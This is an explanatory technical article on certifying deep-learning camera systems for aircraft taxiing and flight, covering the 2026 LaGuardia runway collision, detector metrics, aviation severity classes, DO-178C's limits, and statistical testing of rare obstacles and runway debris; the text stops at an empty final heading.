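# Safety assurance of deep-learning vision for aircraft taxiing and flight

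## What the vision system does and what aviation safety rules require

Deep-learning vision systems for aircraft use cameras and neural networks to find things outside the aircraft, such as the runway ahead, the painted line on a taxiway, a vehicle or another aeroplane. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using example images. A deep network has many layers of weights. Aircraft makers want these systems to warn pilots and, in some designs, to steer the aircraft. Safety assurance means showing an aviation authority, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its job. The established methods for doing this predate trained networks and are poorly suited to them.

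A recent collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport illustrates the hazard on the ground. At 23:37 on 22 March 2026, a CRJ-900 regional jet flying as Air Canada 8646 landed on runway 4 and hit a fire truck that was crossing it. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the sequence. The truck was leading a line of seven vehicles to another aircraft's emergency. The controller cleared them to cross when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground. Eight seconds later he told the truck to stop, but its turret operator did not at first know who the instruction was for. By the time the jet's main wheels touched down, 1,450 feet short of the crossing, the truck had passed the line where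 traffic must hold. They collided about seven seconds after touchdown.

LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, is meant to catch this kind of conflict. It combines radar with radio signals from aircraft and vehicles, shows their positions in the tower and sounds an alert when it predicts a collision. It gave no alert in this case. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, which would have identified each one by radio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had recommended transponders for airport emergency vehicles in May 2025. Because the vehicles stood close together, their radar returns kept merging and separating. The tower display showed two targets instead of seven, and ASDE-X never formed a reliable track of the truck to compare with the jet's. ASDE-X did switch on the red runway entrance lights at the crossing, which respond to an approaching aeroplane, and they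 stayed lit until about three seconds before impact. The NTSB had reached no conclusion about the cause when it issued the report in April, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*.

A camera on the aircraft is appealing largely because it does not need the truck to carry a transponder. But nothing in the NTSB's account supports a claim that a camera would have prevented the accident. The collision happened at night, in light rain, on a wet runway. A vision system would have had to pick one truck out of a cluster of vehicles, and then the system or the pilots would have had to judge that the truck was not going to stop.

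### One image, from the lens to the cockpit

What a network has to detect depends on how the aircraft will use its output. For guidance, it looks for fixed landmarks, such as the runway during the approach and, on the ground, the taxiway centreline, the signs beside it and markings such as the hold line. For collision avoidance, it looks for obstacles, which on the ground are other aircraft, vehicles, people and debris, and in flight are mostly other aircraft, including drones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers both uses in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, with use cases on a visual landing guidance system studied with Daedalean, an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing, and the detection of debris on runways. Landmarks are easier in one respect, because their surveyed positions are fixed and the system can compare the network's output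 with a database. There is no complete list of the obstacles that might appear on a taxiway, or of what each would look like.

As an illustrative example, suppose a forward camera on a landing aircraft takes an image 1,920 pixels wide through a lens that covers 60 degrees. A vehicle ten metres long, seen side-on from 1,100 metres, covers about 15 pixels of that width, and a person standing next to it covers less than one. Software then corrects the lens distortion and scales the image to the fixed size that the network accepts. If that size is 640 pixels across, the vehicle shrinks to five pixels and the person has practically disappeared before the network processes the image. Some designers cut the image into tiles instead of shrinking it, which takes more computing time.

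The object detector, the network that marks objects in an image, passes the pixel values through layers of multiplications and additions and outputs a list of candidates, often thousands. Each candidate has a box (four numbers), a class such as "vehicle" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then discards every candidate whose score is below a chosen threshold and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps the one with the highest score. Training does not guarantee that the score is the probability of being right, so the share of correct boxes among those scored 0.9 may be quite different from 90%.

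Glare or a wet reflection can produce a false box in a single image, so the boxes go to a tracker, which is usually a conventional program. The tracker predicts where each object it already follows should appear next, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and starts a new track for any unmatched box. Trackers commonly report an object only after several images have confirmed it, and keep its track through a few images in which the detector doesn't find it. Requiring three images in a row removes most of the one-frame false alarms but delays the report. At ten images a second, the second and third images add 0.2 seconds. An aircraft at 128 knots, the speed at which the LaGuardia jet touched down, travels 13 metres in that time.

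The step after the tracker depends on the task. For an obstacle, software converts its position in the image into a position on the ground, for instance by using the camera's height and angle and assuming that the ground is flat. It then compares this position with the aircraft's path and alerts the pilot if the two conflict. For a runway, the software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway's edges and corners appear in the image and from the runway's real dimensions. For a taxiway centreline, it calculates how far the aircraft is to one side of the line and how far its heading is off, and a controller converts these into a nosewheel command. The aircraft's movement then changes the camera's view, so an error in one image affects what the next image contains. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

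### How engineers score a detector

A detector's box rarely matches a hand-drawn box exactly, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and testers often count 0.5 or higher as a match.

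If a detector's box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high and sits 2 pixels to the right of a true box of the same size, the two share 760 square pixels and together cover 840, so the IoU is 0.90. For a distant object whose box is 4 pixels by 4, the same 2-pixel error leaves a shared area of 8 and a total of 24, so the IoU is 0.33. The usual rule counts this as both a missed object and a false alarm, although the box would be good enough to warn a pilot. For runways, the rule is too lenient. A box that sits 5% of its width too far to one side still scores 0.90, but on a runway 45 metres wide that is an error of more than two metres.

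Once testers have defined a match, they can calculate precision and recall. If the test images contain 100 vehicles and the detector, with its confidence threshold at 0.5, reports 95 boxes, of which 90 match a vehicle, there are five false alarms and ten misses. Precision, the share of reports that are right, is 90 out of 95, or 95%. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector might find 97 of the vehicles but report 140 boxes, which raises recall to 97% and lowers precision to 69%. At 0.8, it might report 71 boxes with 70 of them right, for a precision of 99% and a recall of 70%. The developer can choose a point on this precision-recall curve by setting the threshold, but only a better detector or better images will move the curve.

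Neither number accounts for how misses are spread over time. Recall is 90% whether the ten misses are ten vehicles that are each missed in one image, a gap that a tracker will bridge, or a single truck that is missed in ten consecutive images while the aircraft closes on it. Aircraft safety rules use flight hours, and converting a per-image rate to a per-hour rate requires many assumptions.

### Severity classes and their limits

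For large aeroplanes, the limits are in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular that explains how an applicant can comply with the US rule on system safety. The applicant analyses failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, or on the people in and around it, that one or more failures or errors contribute to. The applicant grades each one by the severity of its effect, and the grade determines how often it may happen and the design assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour that developers must apply to the software involved. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes how severity maps to DAL, and Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools, lists how many objectives the software standard, DO-178C, sets at each level.

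| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
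| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | 0 |

Each probability is an average over the whole life of an aircraft type. It is the number of times the condition is expected to occur on all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. In that time, a major failure condition would occur 900 times at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a hazardous one nine times at 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁹ the expected number is 0.09, which roughly matches the FAA's description of a catastrophic condition as one that nobody anticipates in the life of the type. "Multiple" deaths means two or more, so a system failure that led to a collision like the one at LaGuardia would belong in the top row.

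The class depends on how the network is used. An object detector that adds a warning for pilots who are looking out of the window might cause a minor or major failure condition when it misses a truck. The same detector, with the same weights, could cause a catastrophic one if the aircraft steers or brakes on its output and nobody is in a position to intervene. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the applicant is responsible for proposing and justifying the levels for the function and for each item of hardware or software that performs it.

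The rule for catastrophic conditions requires more than a low probability of failure. No single failure may lead to such a condition, however improbable that failure is, and the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Independence is hard to show for vision systems. Two cameras that feed two copies of one network protect well against a broken camera but very little against low sun or an odd-looking vehicle, because both copies are likely to go wrong on the same scene.

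The probability limits were never much use for software. Engineers can measure the rate at which a hydraulic pump wears out, but software fails because of mistakes in it, not wear. For simple systems, the FAA accepts exhaustive testing and inspection to find these mistakes. For complex ones, where nobody can list all the states or run all the tests, it accepts "development assurance", which means planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. A DAL A program therefore comes with evidence that its developers followed the strictest process, rather than a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A trained network doesn't fit this approach, because it makes errors at a rate testers can observe even when all the hardware works and the programmers did their jobs properly.

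### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

Aviation software is developed under DO-178C, a standard published jointly by the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes it as the primary document by which the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada approve commercial aerospace software. Its central idea is tracing. Developers break down what the system must do into software requirements, then more detailed requirements, then code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code. A line without a requirement may do something nobody asked for. Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a line that should not be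 there.

This works well for a rule such as "if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked, sound the horn". A programmer can write it in a few lines, and a tester can try values on either side of 500 feet.

"Report any person on the runway" is a good requirement for the system as a whole, but a more detailed requirement would have to define which arrangements of pixels are a person. A person may be standing, kneeling, half hidden behind a wheel, in a reflective jacket or in dark clothes at dusk, and may be four pixels high or four hundred. Nobody can write that rule, which is why developers train a network instead. They collect images, label the people in them and let the training procedure find weights that reproduce the labels. The labelled images take the place of detailed written requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*,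 by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, makes the same point that the intended behaviour emerges from training, whereas the standard calls for statements that the software "shall" do something.

Tracing weights to requirements also fails, because a network may have millions of weights and a typical one helps recognise people, trucks and runway signs alike. An auditor therefore cannot usefully ask which requirement a particular weight serves, or use that question to find unintended behaviour.

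The loss of code coverage as a useful measure is perhaps the least obvious of these problems. Conventional code has many branches, and each test runs only some of them, so the share of code that the tests have run helps show how thorough they are. The code that runs a neural network is mostly loops that multiply and add, and it executes nearly the same instructions for a picture of a fire truck as for a blank frame. Full coverage therefore shows almost nothing about the detector. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons (the network's units of calculation) to some degree, so one test case can produce 100% coverage.

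Once developers freeze the weights of the detectors discussed here, the same image gives the same boxes, apart from small differences in how processors round numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Non-determinism therefore does not seem to explain the mismatch, although *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* lists it among the obstacles to verification, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that ordinary repeatable testing cannot verify a system whose output is non-deterministic by design. Testing a detector is difficult because a result on one image does not carry over to others. When the gear warning works at 499 feet, a tester can read the code and see that it will also work at 300. When the detector finds a truck in one image, she has no comparable ground for saying that it will find the truck in the next, taken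 from a metre closer and with the sun a little lower.

DO-178C still applies to the conventional software in the vision system, including the code that applies the confidence threshold, the tracker and the logic that raises the alert. It also covers the program that runs the network on the aircraft. This matters because developers train the network on powerful machines and then move it to a much smaller flight computer, which can introduce subtle discrepancies. An applicant can use the existing standards to show that the flight computer performs the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network recognises fire trucks.

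SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written jointly with EUROCAE, reviewed whether existing software, hardware and system standards are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. EASA and the FAA agree, and both now ask for additional evidence about the trained component. Much of that evidence has to be performance measured on images as precision, recall and position error, while the limits the aircraft must meet are still expressed in failures per flight hour.

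## From errors in single images to failures per flight hour

Suppose an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, and the other aircraft is in view for 17 seconds. At ten images a second, the camera takes 360 million images in those hours, and the other aircraft appears in 170 of them. A detector that never reported anything would be correct on 99.99995% of the images but would miss the aircraft on a collision course.

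Accuracy per image is useless as a safety figure for that reason. Recall is more informative, since it leaves out the empty images, but it is still a count of images, and accidents happen in encounters. An encounter is one complete meeting with an obstacle, from the first moment the camera could show it until the aircraft has passed it. The conversion to flight hours goes through encounters:

failures per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability that the system misses the encounter × probability that nothing else prevents the accident

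If an encounter occurs once per 10,000 flight hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) and the network misses it with probability 10⁻³, the product of the first two factors is 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is the limit for a hazardous failure condition and a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic one. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would require the pilots, the controller or an independent sensor to prevent the accident in 99 of every 100 encounters the network misses.

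The encounter rate depends on where and how the aircraft flies, so the same equipment could meet a limit at a quiet airfield and exceed it at a busy one. A report that comes too late to act on has to count as a miss. The last factor is easy to underestimate because it concerns only the encounters the network has already missed. If the network missed a truck because of low sun, the pilots are looking into the same sun, so their average performance on clear days does not apply.

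A detector can raise a false alarm on any image, even when there is no encounter. At ten images a second, it processes 36,000 images an hour. If it reports a non-existent object in one image out of 10,000, it produces 3.6 raw alarms an hour, or about one every 17 minutes.

### What a tracker gains from several images

The tracker is meant to improve on these raw numbers. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes one, from EASA's traffic-detection project with Daedalean, intended to reduce both misses and false alarms.

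Suppose a detector misses a visible vehicle in one image out of ten, and a tracker reports an object once the detector has found it in three of the last ten images. If the errors are independent, the probability of fewer than three detections in ten images is about 4 in 10 million. The 3.6 false alarms an hour drop to about one in 770,000 hours, even if the tracker counts false boxes in different parts of the image as the same object. By this arithmetic, a detector with 90% recall would be good enough for almost any use after one second of images.

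But the errors are not independent, because successive images are nearly identical. When two aircraft fly straight towards a collision at constant speed, each stays at the same bearing from the other. The other aircraft therefore appears at almost the same point in the image, in front of the same patch of sky, and grows slowly. If the sun is behind it in the first image, the sun is probably still behind it in the hundredth.

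Suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000, glare, fog or an odd shape spoils every image. Recall falls from 90% to 89.9%, a change that few tests would detect. The probability of missing an encounter rises from 4 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, more than 2,000 times higher. Neither a faster camera nor a tracker that waits longer helps. Almost all the risk comes from how often such conditions occur, which recall on a test set barely reflects.

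Flight tests have shown an effect of this kind. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, put six cameras and a collision-avoidance program on a six-rotor drone and sent it towards other drones on paths that would bring them too close. They also ran 12,000 simulated encounters, in which the real onboard computer processed artificial images. In simulation, the two drones still came too close in 10% of encounters when the other drone was above the horizon, with sky behind it, and in 91% when it was below the horizon, with ground behind it. The average over all the simulations, 51%, describes neither situation. In the matching real flights, the drones came too close in none of the six above-horizon flights and four of the six below-horizon flights. Six flights are very few, and the avoidance program may have caused some of the failures, but both groups used the same types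 of approach path and the background was the main difference. The below-horizon results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the system "consistently ensures self-separation across diverse scenarios".

False alarms also persist from image to image. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) tested a system that reported an aircraft only after detecting it in a set number of consecutive images. When the system required 16 images, it still raised 48 false alarms an hour, and the rate fell to zero only when it required 31. If errors were independent, 16 in a row would almost never occur unless the detector was wrong in most images, so these alarms probably came from objects on the ground that kept looking like aircraft.

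### How far away a camera can find an aircraft

A tracker can only use the images it gets before it is too late to turn. At 2 kilometres, a light aircraft's 10-metre wingspan covers an angle of 10/2,000 radians, or 0.29 degrees. A camera with 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees has about 67 pixels per degree, so the wings cover about 19 pixels. The wings are very thin, and a fuselage 1.5 metres across covers only about three pixels. If the two aircraft close at 120 metres per second (about 230 knots), they meet in about 17 seconds. In that time the tracker has to confirm the object, the pilot has to understand the alert and find the traffic, and the aircraft has to move out of the way.

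An object's size in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. At 4 kilometres there would be 33 seconds left, but the wings would cover fewer than 10 pixels. Doubling the camera's resolution in both directions doubles the range at which an object reaches a given size in pixels, but also gives the computer four times as many pixels to process.

The number of pixels needed depends on the detector. Kapoor and colleagues used an earlier system from the same university, Carnegie Mellon. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of that system against a real helicopter. From those results, Kapoor and colleagues calculated that an object must cover about 14 pixels to have a 95% probability of being tracked. For the small drones in their own tests, this meant reliable detection at 287 metres for one type and 525 metres for a larger, faster one. At head-on closing speeds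 of 20 and 40 metres per second respectively, these distances leave 13 to 14 seconds before a collision.

For small drones, the industry standard ASTM F3442 turns such numbers into a requirement by setting a 95% probability of track at a range that depends on how fast the drone flies and how sharply it can turn. Ghosh and colleagues list five combinations of speed and turning ability, which need ranges between 666 and 1,222 metres. AirTrack kept above 95% out to 700 metres, and they count two of the five as satisfied, although one of those needs 703 metres. The standard does not specify how to calculate the probability, so they used the share of images in which the tracker was tracking the aircraft. As the earlier arithmetic showed, 95% of images can mean a brief gap in every encounter or the complete loss of one encounter in twenty.

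### Benchmarks that count encounters

The best-known public test for airborne traffic does count encounters. Amazon released its Airborne Object Tracking data in 2021 for a contest on the platform AIcrowd. Two aircraft with cameras and GPS flew planned approaches toward each other, and people labelled every airborne object in the images by hand. The dataset contains 164 hours of flight in nearly 5,000 sequences of about two minutes each.

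The rules in AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge* count an encounter as detected if the system tracks the other aircraft for at least three seconds, either before it comes within 300 metres or in the first three seconds of the encounter. At the highest closing speed in the data, 70 metres per second, 300 metres leaves just over four seconds. A false track counts as one false alarm however many images it lasts, on the reasoning that it would set off one needless manoeuvre. Only entries with at most 0.5 false alarms per flight hour qualified for the ranking. For very small objects, the rules also enlarge the predicted and true boxes before comparing them, because a two-pixel error would otherwise greatly reduce the IoU of a distant aircraft.

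On AIcrowd's final leaderboard, the winning entry detected 95.1% of encounters with 0.30 false alarms per hour, and the runner-up detected 83.5% with 0.46. These scores are consistent with a hidden test set of 103 encounters and about 13 hours of flight, so the winner seems to have missed five encounters and raised four false alarms. Assuming one encounter per 10,000 flight hours and a 5% chance of missing it, the system would fail 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour before other barriers are counted. A test of 103 encounters is too small to support a claim of one miss in 1,000, even if the system detects all of them.

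The contest had a second ranking for single images, and several entries appear in both. These are the scores from AIcrowd, with rates rounded:

| Entry | Aircraft found, per image | Encounters detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's second entry | 85% | 91% | 0.23 |
| Runner-up | 80% | 83% | 0.46 |
| Organisers' baseline | 68% | 73% | 0.61 |
| Third place | 41% | 44% | 0.30 |

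The two columns are only a few points apart. If the misses were scattered at random, a tracker could bridge most of the gaps, and a system that found the aircraft in 68% of images would follow it through nearly every encounter. Systems seem instead to find a given aircraft in most images or in hardly any. Contestants could also discard short or doubtful tracks to stay within the false-alarm limit, which may explain some of the missed encounters.

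AirTrack has the opposite pattern. On a mix of Amazon sequences held back from training and their own flight tests, Ghosh and colleagues report a recall of 46% per image and a detection rate of 96% per encounter. Their recall includes aircraft that are often well over a kilometre away, while the contest's per-image score covered only those within 700 metres. AirTrack seems to miss aircraft mostly early in an encounter, when they look tiny and there is still time to detect them.

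The contest data also come mostly from conditions that make detection easier. Amazon recorded them only in good daylight, and 80% of the labelled aircraft are above the horizon. Visibility is poor in 5% of the sequences, and another 5% have sun flare, backlighting or overexposure. The data therefore have the fewest examples of the conditions that can make a detector fail for a whole encounter. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), developers also build and evaluate most systems for spotting drones from the ground in clear air.

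### What a false alarm costs

At the contest winner's rate of 0.30 false alarms an hour, a crew that met one real collision threat every 10,000 hours would get about 3,000 false alarms for each real threat. After that many false alarms, pilots can't be expected to react quickly to the next alert.

If the aircraft acts on the alert automatically, a false alarm is itself a hazard. Braking hard late in the take-off run for a truck that isn't there can leave too little runway to stop on. On a taxiway, it can throw cabin crew off their feet and surprise the crew of the aircraft behind. On approach, the likely response is a go-around, in which the crew abandon the landing and climb away. Crews train for this, but it adds workload close to the ground and puts the aircraft back among other traffic. The last minute of an approach contains 600 images, so at a raw false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per image,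 about one landing in 17 would have a false alarm. A tracker will remove most of these, but it may not remove a reflection on a wet runway that persists throughout the approach.

The same calculation applies to needless manoeuvres. If the aircraft manoeuvred at every one of the 0.30 false alarms an hour, and one such manoeuvre in a million ended in an accident, the accident rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the rate from missed encounters in the first example. Drone engineers also recognise this risk. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) includes a requirement to minimise false alarms because unnecessary manoeuvres "could be disruptive or hazardous". According to the rules of Amazon's contest, leaving the planned route exposes a drone to obstacles that its camera has not yet seen.

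A nuisance alert, which warns of a real aircraft that would have passed safely, can also do harm. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 encounters between an Amazon delivery drone and crewed aircraft, each with and without avoidance. Without avoidance, 980 encounters ended in a collision. When the drone steered directly away from the point where it expected the other aircraft to pass, 81 did, and 48 of those collisions would not have happened if the drone had carried on. A second avoidance rule, which took into account that a camera measures direction well and distance badly, cut the total to 34 collisions, nine of them caused by the manoeuvre.

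The better rule therefore has a risk ratio (collisions with avoidance divided by collisions without it) of 3.5%. This makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because 566 of the 980 collisions were with hot-air balloons, and the drone avoided all but one of them. For the other aircraft types together, the ratio is 8%. The simulation generated detections with a probability that depended on distance, rather than from images. Unless the model includes other factors, it would not reproduce an encounter in which glare hides the other aircraft throughout.

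A developer can trade false alarms against misses by changing the detector, its threshold or the number of images that the tracker requires. *AVOIDDS* (2023), a dataset and simulator for detecting aircraft, compares two detectors. The first has a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 90.7%, and the second has a precision of 88.4% and a recall of 92.8%. For every 1,000 aircraft, the second finds 21 more than the first but adds about 120 false reports. The gap in recall widens under low stratus cloud, where the second detector reaches 91% and the first 85%, so the better choice may depend on the weather.

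Requiring more images before responding leaves less distance in which to act. At ten images a second and a closing speed of 120 metres per second, waiting for 31 in a row instead of 16 uses up another 180 metres. A designer can reduce this problem by matching the response to the evidence, for example by showing a doubtful track as a symbol on the display and braking automatically only for a well-confirmed one. The pilots then see the doubtful track early, but only they can act on it.

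## Rare obstacles and the limits of testing

A miss rate is an average over the objects in the test data, and most of those objects are ordinary. Airports try to keep people, animals and debris off runways, so cameras on airliners rarely record them there. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) uses video that Airbus collected on 400 flights over two years. If a person strays into an aircraft's path on one flight in 10,000, there is about a 4% chance that 400 flights include at least one case.

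Road and drone datasets have the same problem. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a system that sorts passing vehicles into six types. Cars and SUVs make up 86% of its 16,581 training images. Commercial trucks make up 0.5%, or about 83 images, and each of the two test sets has only ten of them. *AU-AIR* (2020) scores each class of road user filmed from a drone by average precision, which condenses the precision-recall curve for that class into a number between 0 and 100. One detector averages 30 over eight classes but scores 52 on buses, 12 on bicycles and 5 on motorbikes. Another averages 20 but scores 0.01 on both bicycles and motorbikes.

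Wires are also almost too thin to see. In images from a camera with 67 pixels per degree, a cable 2 centimetres thick is less than one pixel wide beyond about 76 metres. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers that distance in 1.3 seconds.

### What an overall score hides

When people are rare in a test set, a tester who looks only at overall recall would hardly notice whether the detector can find them. Suppose a test set has 10,000 objects, of which 9,950 are aircraft, vehicles and signs, and 50 are people. If the detector finds 99.5% of the common objects and 60% of the people, its overall recall is about 99.3%. Overall recall would be about 99.0% if it found none of the people and 99.5% if it found all of them.

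Reporting recall separately for people solves that problem, but 50 people are a small sample. Testers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. For 30 people found out of 50, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the detector might miss anywhere from about a quarter of people to more than half. For the common objects, it runs only from 99.3% to 99.6%. Testers would need about 370 people to narrow the first interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate.

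The result for "person" is also an average, because some people are much easier to detect than others. Five postures, four kinds of light and three distances make 60 combinations, which is more than the number of people in the test. Developers can't report a useful figure for every combination, so they have to decide which groups matter, and they should do so before they see the results. Otherwise they can hide a group's poor results by merging it with a group that did better.

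### The rule of three

Aviation needs much lower miss rates than 40%, and a good system may have no misses at all in a test. That doesn't mean its miss rate is zero. If the system misses each encounter with probability p, and the test has n independent encounters, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

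(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claim that the system misses at most one encounter in 1,000 needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and a claim of one in a million needs about 3 million. A test with some misses can support the same claims, but it has to be longer:

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 10⁻³ | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 10⁻⁶ |
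|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

The tester has to fix the number of encounters in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good makes a lucky result more likely. If developers change the weights, the count starts again, because the old results belong to a different network. Encounters that developers used to find and correct a fault can't be reused as tests, because they have in effect become training data.

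The winner of Amazon's contest apparently missed five of 103 encounters, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 10%. Real encounters are too rare to provide enough tests. If one occurs every 10,000 flight hours, collecting 3,000 would take 30 million hours, or ten years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Collecting three million would take the same fleet 10,000 years.

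The rule of three requires independent trials, and successive images of the same truck are not independent, so the 3 million images that a camera collects in 83 hours, at ten a second, do not count as 3 million trials. *Enhancing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving by Optimizing Anchor Generation* (2021) uses road data from Waymo in which about 150,000 test images come from 150 scenes, each 20 seconds long. If a detector made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate would be 2 in 100,000 if each image counted as a trial, and 2 in 100 if each scene did.

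A formula from survey statistics converts repeated images of a scene into an equivalent number of independent images. If a scene has m images, and r is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, the scene is equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent images. For 1,000 images, that is about two if the correlation is 0.5 and about ten if it is 0.1. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024), which covers a system that warns landing pilots of vehicles on the runway, more cautiously treats all the images in the life of a track, together with the surrounding conditions, as one sample.

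Some aviation networks can be checked without relying on statistics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites EASA for the point that no finite test set can certify correctness over a large input space. The paper deals with networks that compress a table of collision-avoidance advice. Its method checks the network against every entry in the table and stores a correction wherever the network is wrong. This works because the table lists every input with its correct answer, and nobody has such a table for camera images.

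### Too few examples, the wrong class or no class

A detector can fail on a rare obstacle for several reasons, which need different solutions. If the developer has a class for people but only 50 examples of them, the weakness is at least visible, because the results list that class separately with a wide uncertainty interval. More examples will improve both training and testing.

A detector can also find an object but give it the wrong class. The usual scoring counts a truck labelled "aircraft" as both a miss and a false alarm, although a pilot would stop for a warning of either a truck or an aircraft. Such confusion is dangerous when later software treats the classes differently, for instance by ignoring anything labelled as a sign. It can also make the detector miss the object entirely. If an object scores 0.4 as a person and 0.4 as a vehicle, a threshold of 0.5 removes both detections.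 Where only the presence of an obstacle matters, a developer can avoid this by merging the classes.

Neither solution works for an object that has no class, such as a ladder, a loose tarpaulin or a horse. Detectors normally learn to treat everything without a label as background, so if ladders appear unlabelled in the training images, the network learns to ignore them. The results for each class don't show this because there is no row for ladders.

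Adding a class called "other" helps less than it seems to. *Obstacle Detection for BVLOS Drones* (2021) has only two classes, "Person" and "Obstacle", with "Obstacle" covering anything a drone should not land on. The network learns this class from the objects in eight videos filmed at two locations. The first version of the dataset had only 12 test images. Even if the images were independent and the network found the obstacles in all 12, a miss rate as high as 22% would still be plausible.

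### Runway debris as a test case

Runway debris combines all these difficulties and can be deadly. In 2000, a strip of metal on a Paris runway burst a tyre on a Concorde during takeoff, and the crash killed 113 people. In *AI-Powered Runway Safety*, Yellakara and Surapu (2026) use that accident to argue for automatic detection and note that manual inspection is still the standard method.

The FAA's *Airport Foreign Object Debris (FOD) Detection Equipment* (2009) specifies what such equipment must detect. Debris can be of any material, colour or size. In a one-year study that the document cites, over 60% of the items were metal, 18% were rubber and nearly half were dark. Common pieces measure 3 by 3 centimetres or less. The equipment must detect a metal cylinder about 3 centimetres high and a white, grey or black ball the size of a golf ball. It must also detect 90% of a group of objects drawn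 from ten categories, including a wrench, a lug nut, a fuel cap and a piece of tyre. If the group contains one object from each category, a system that never detects tyre rubber could still pass that part of the test. Equipment that can show its operators the object may average at most one false alarm a day over 90 days.

A forward-looking camera on an aircraft is badly placed to detect small objects on a runway. At 67 pixels per degree, a golf ball covers about half a pixel at 300 metres and reaches ten pixels only at 16 metres. The FAA document describes fixed cameras beside the runway, five to eight per runway, that can detect a 2-centimetre object at up to 300 metres. Recent studies have used fixed cameras or drones.

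*FOD-A* (Munyer, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public dataset with 31 classes of debris and about 33,900 labelled objects. The images are video frames taken at 15 per second, so at one object per image the dataset amounts to about 38 minutes of video, or an average of 73 seconds per class. If a developer splits such images at random, nearly identical ones end up in both the training and test sets, and the test score will be too high.

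They tested two standard detectors on this data. SSD classified 72% of objects correctly and YOLOv3 only 12%, although according to the paper YOLOv3 regularly drew correct boxes. If so, it was confusing classes, which matters little to someone who only needs to know that something is on the runway. But they measured box overlap only for correctly classified objects, where it averaged 48%, so this figure doesn't show how good the boxes were for the other 88%.

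### Detecting anything on the pavement

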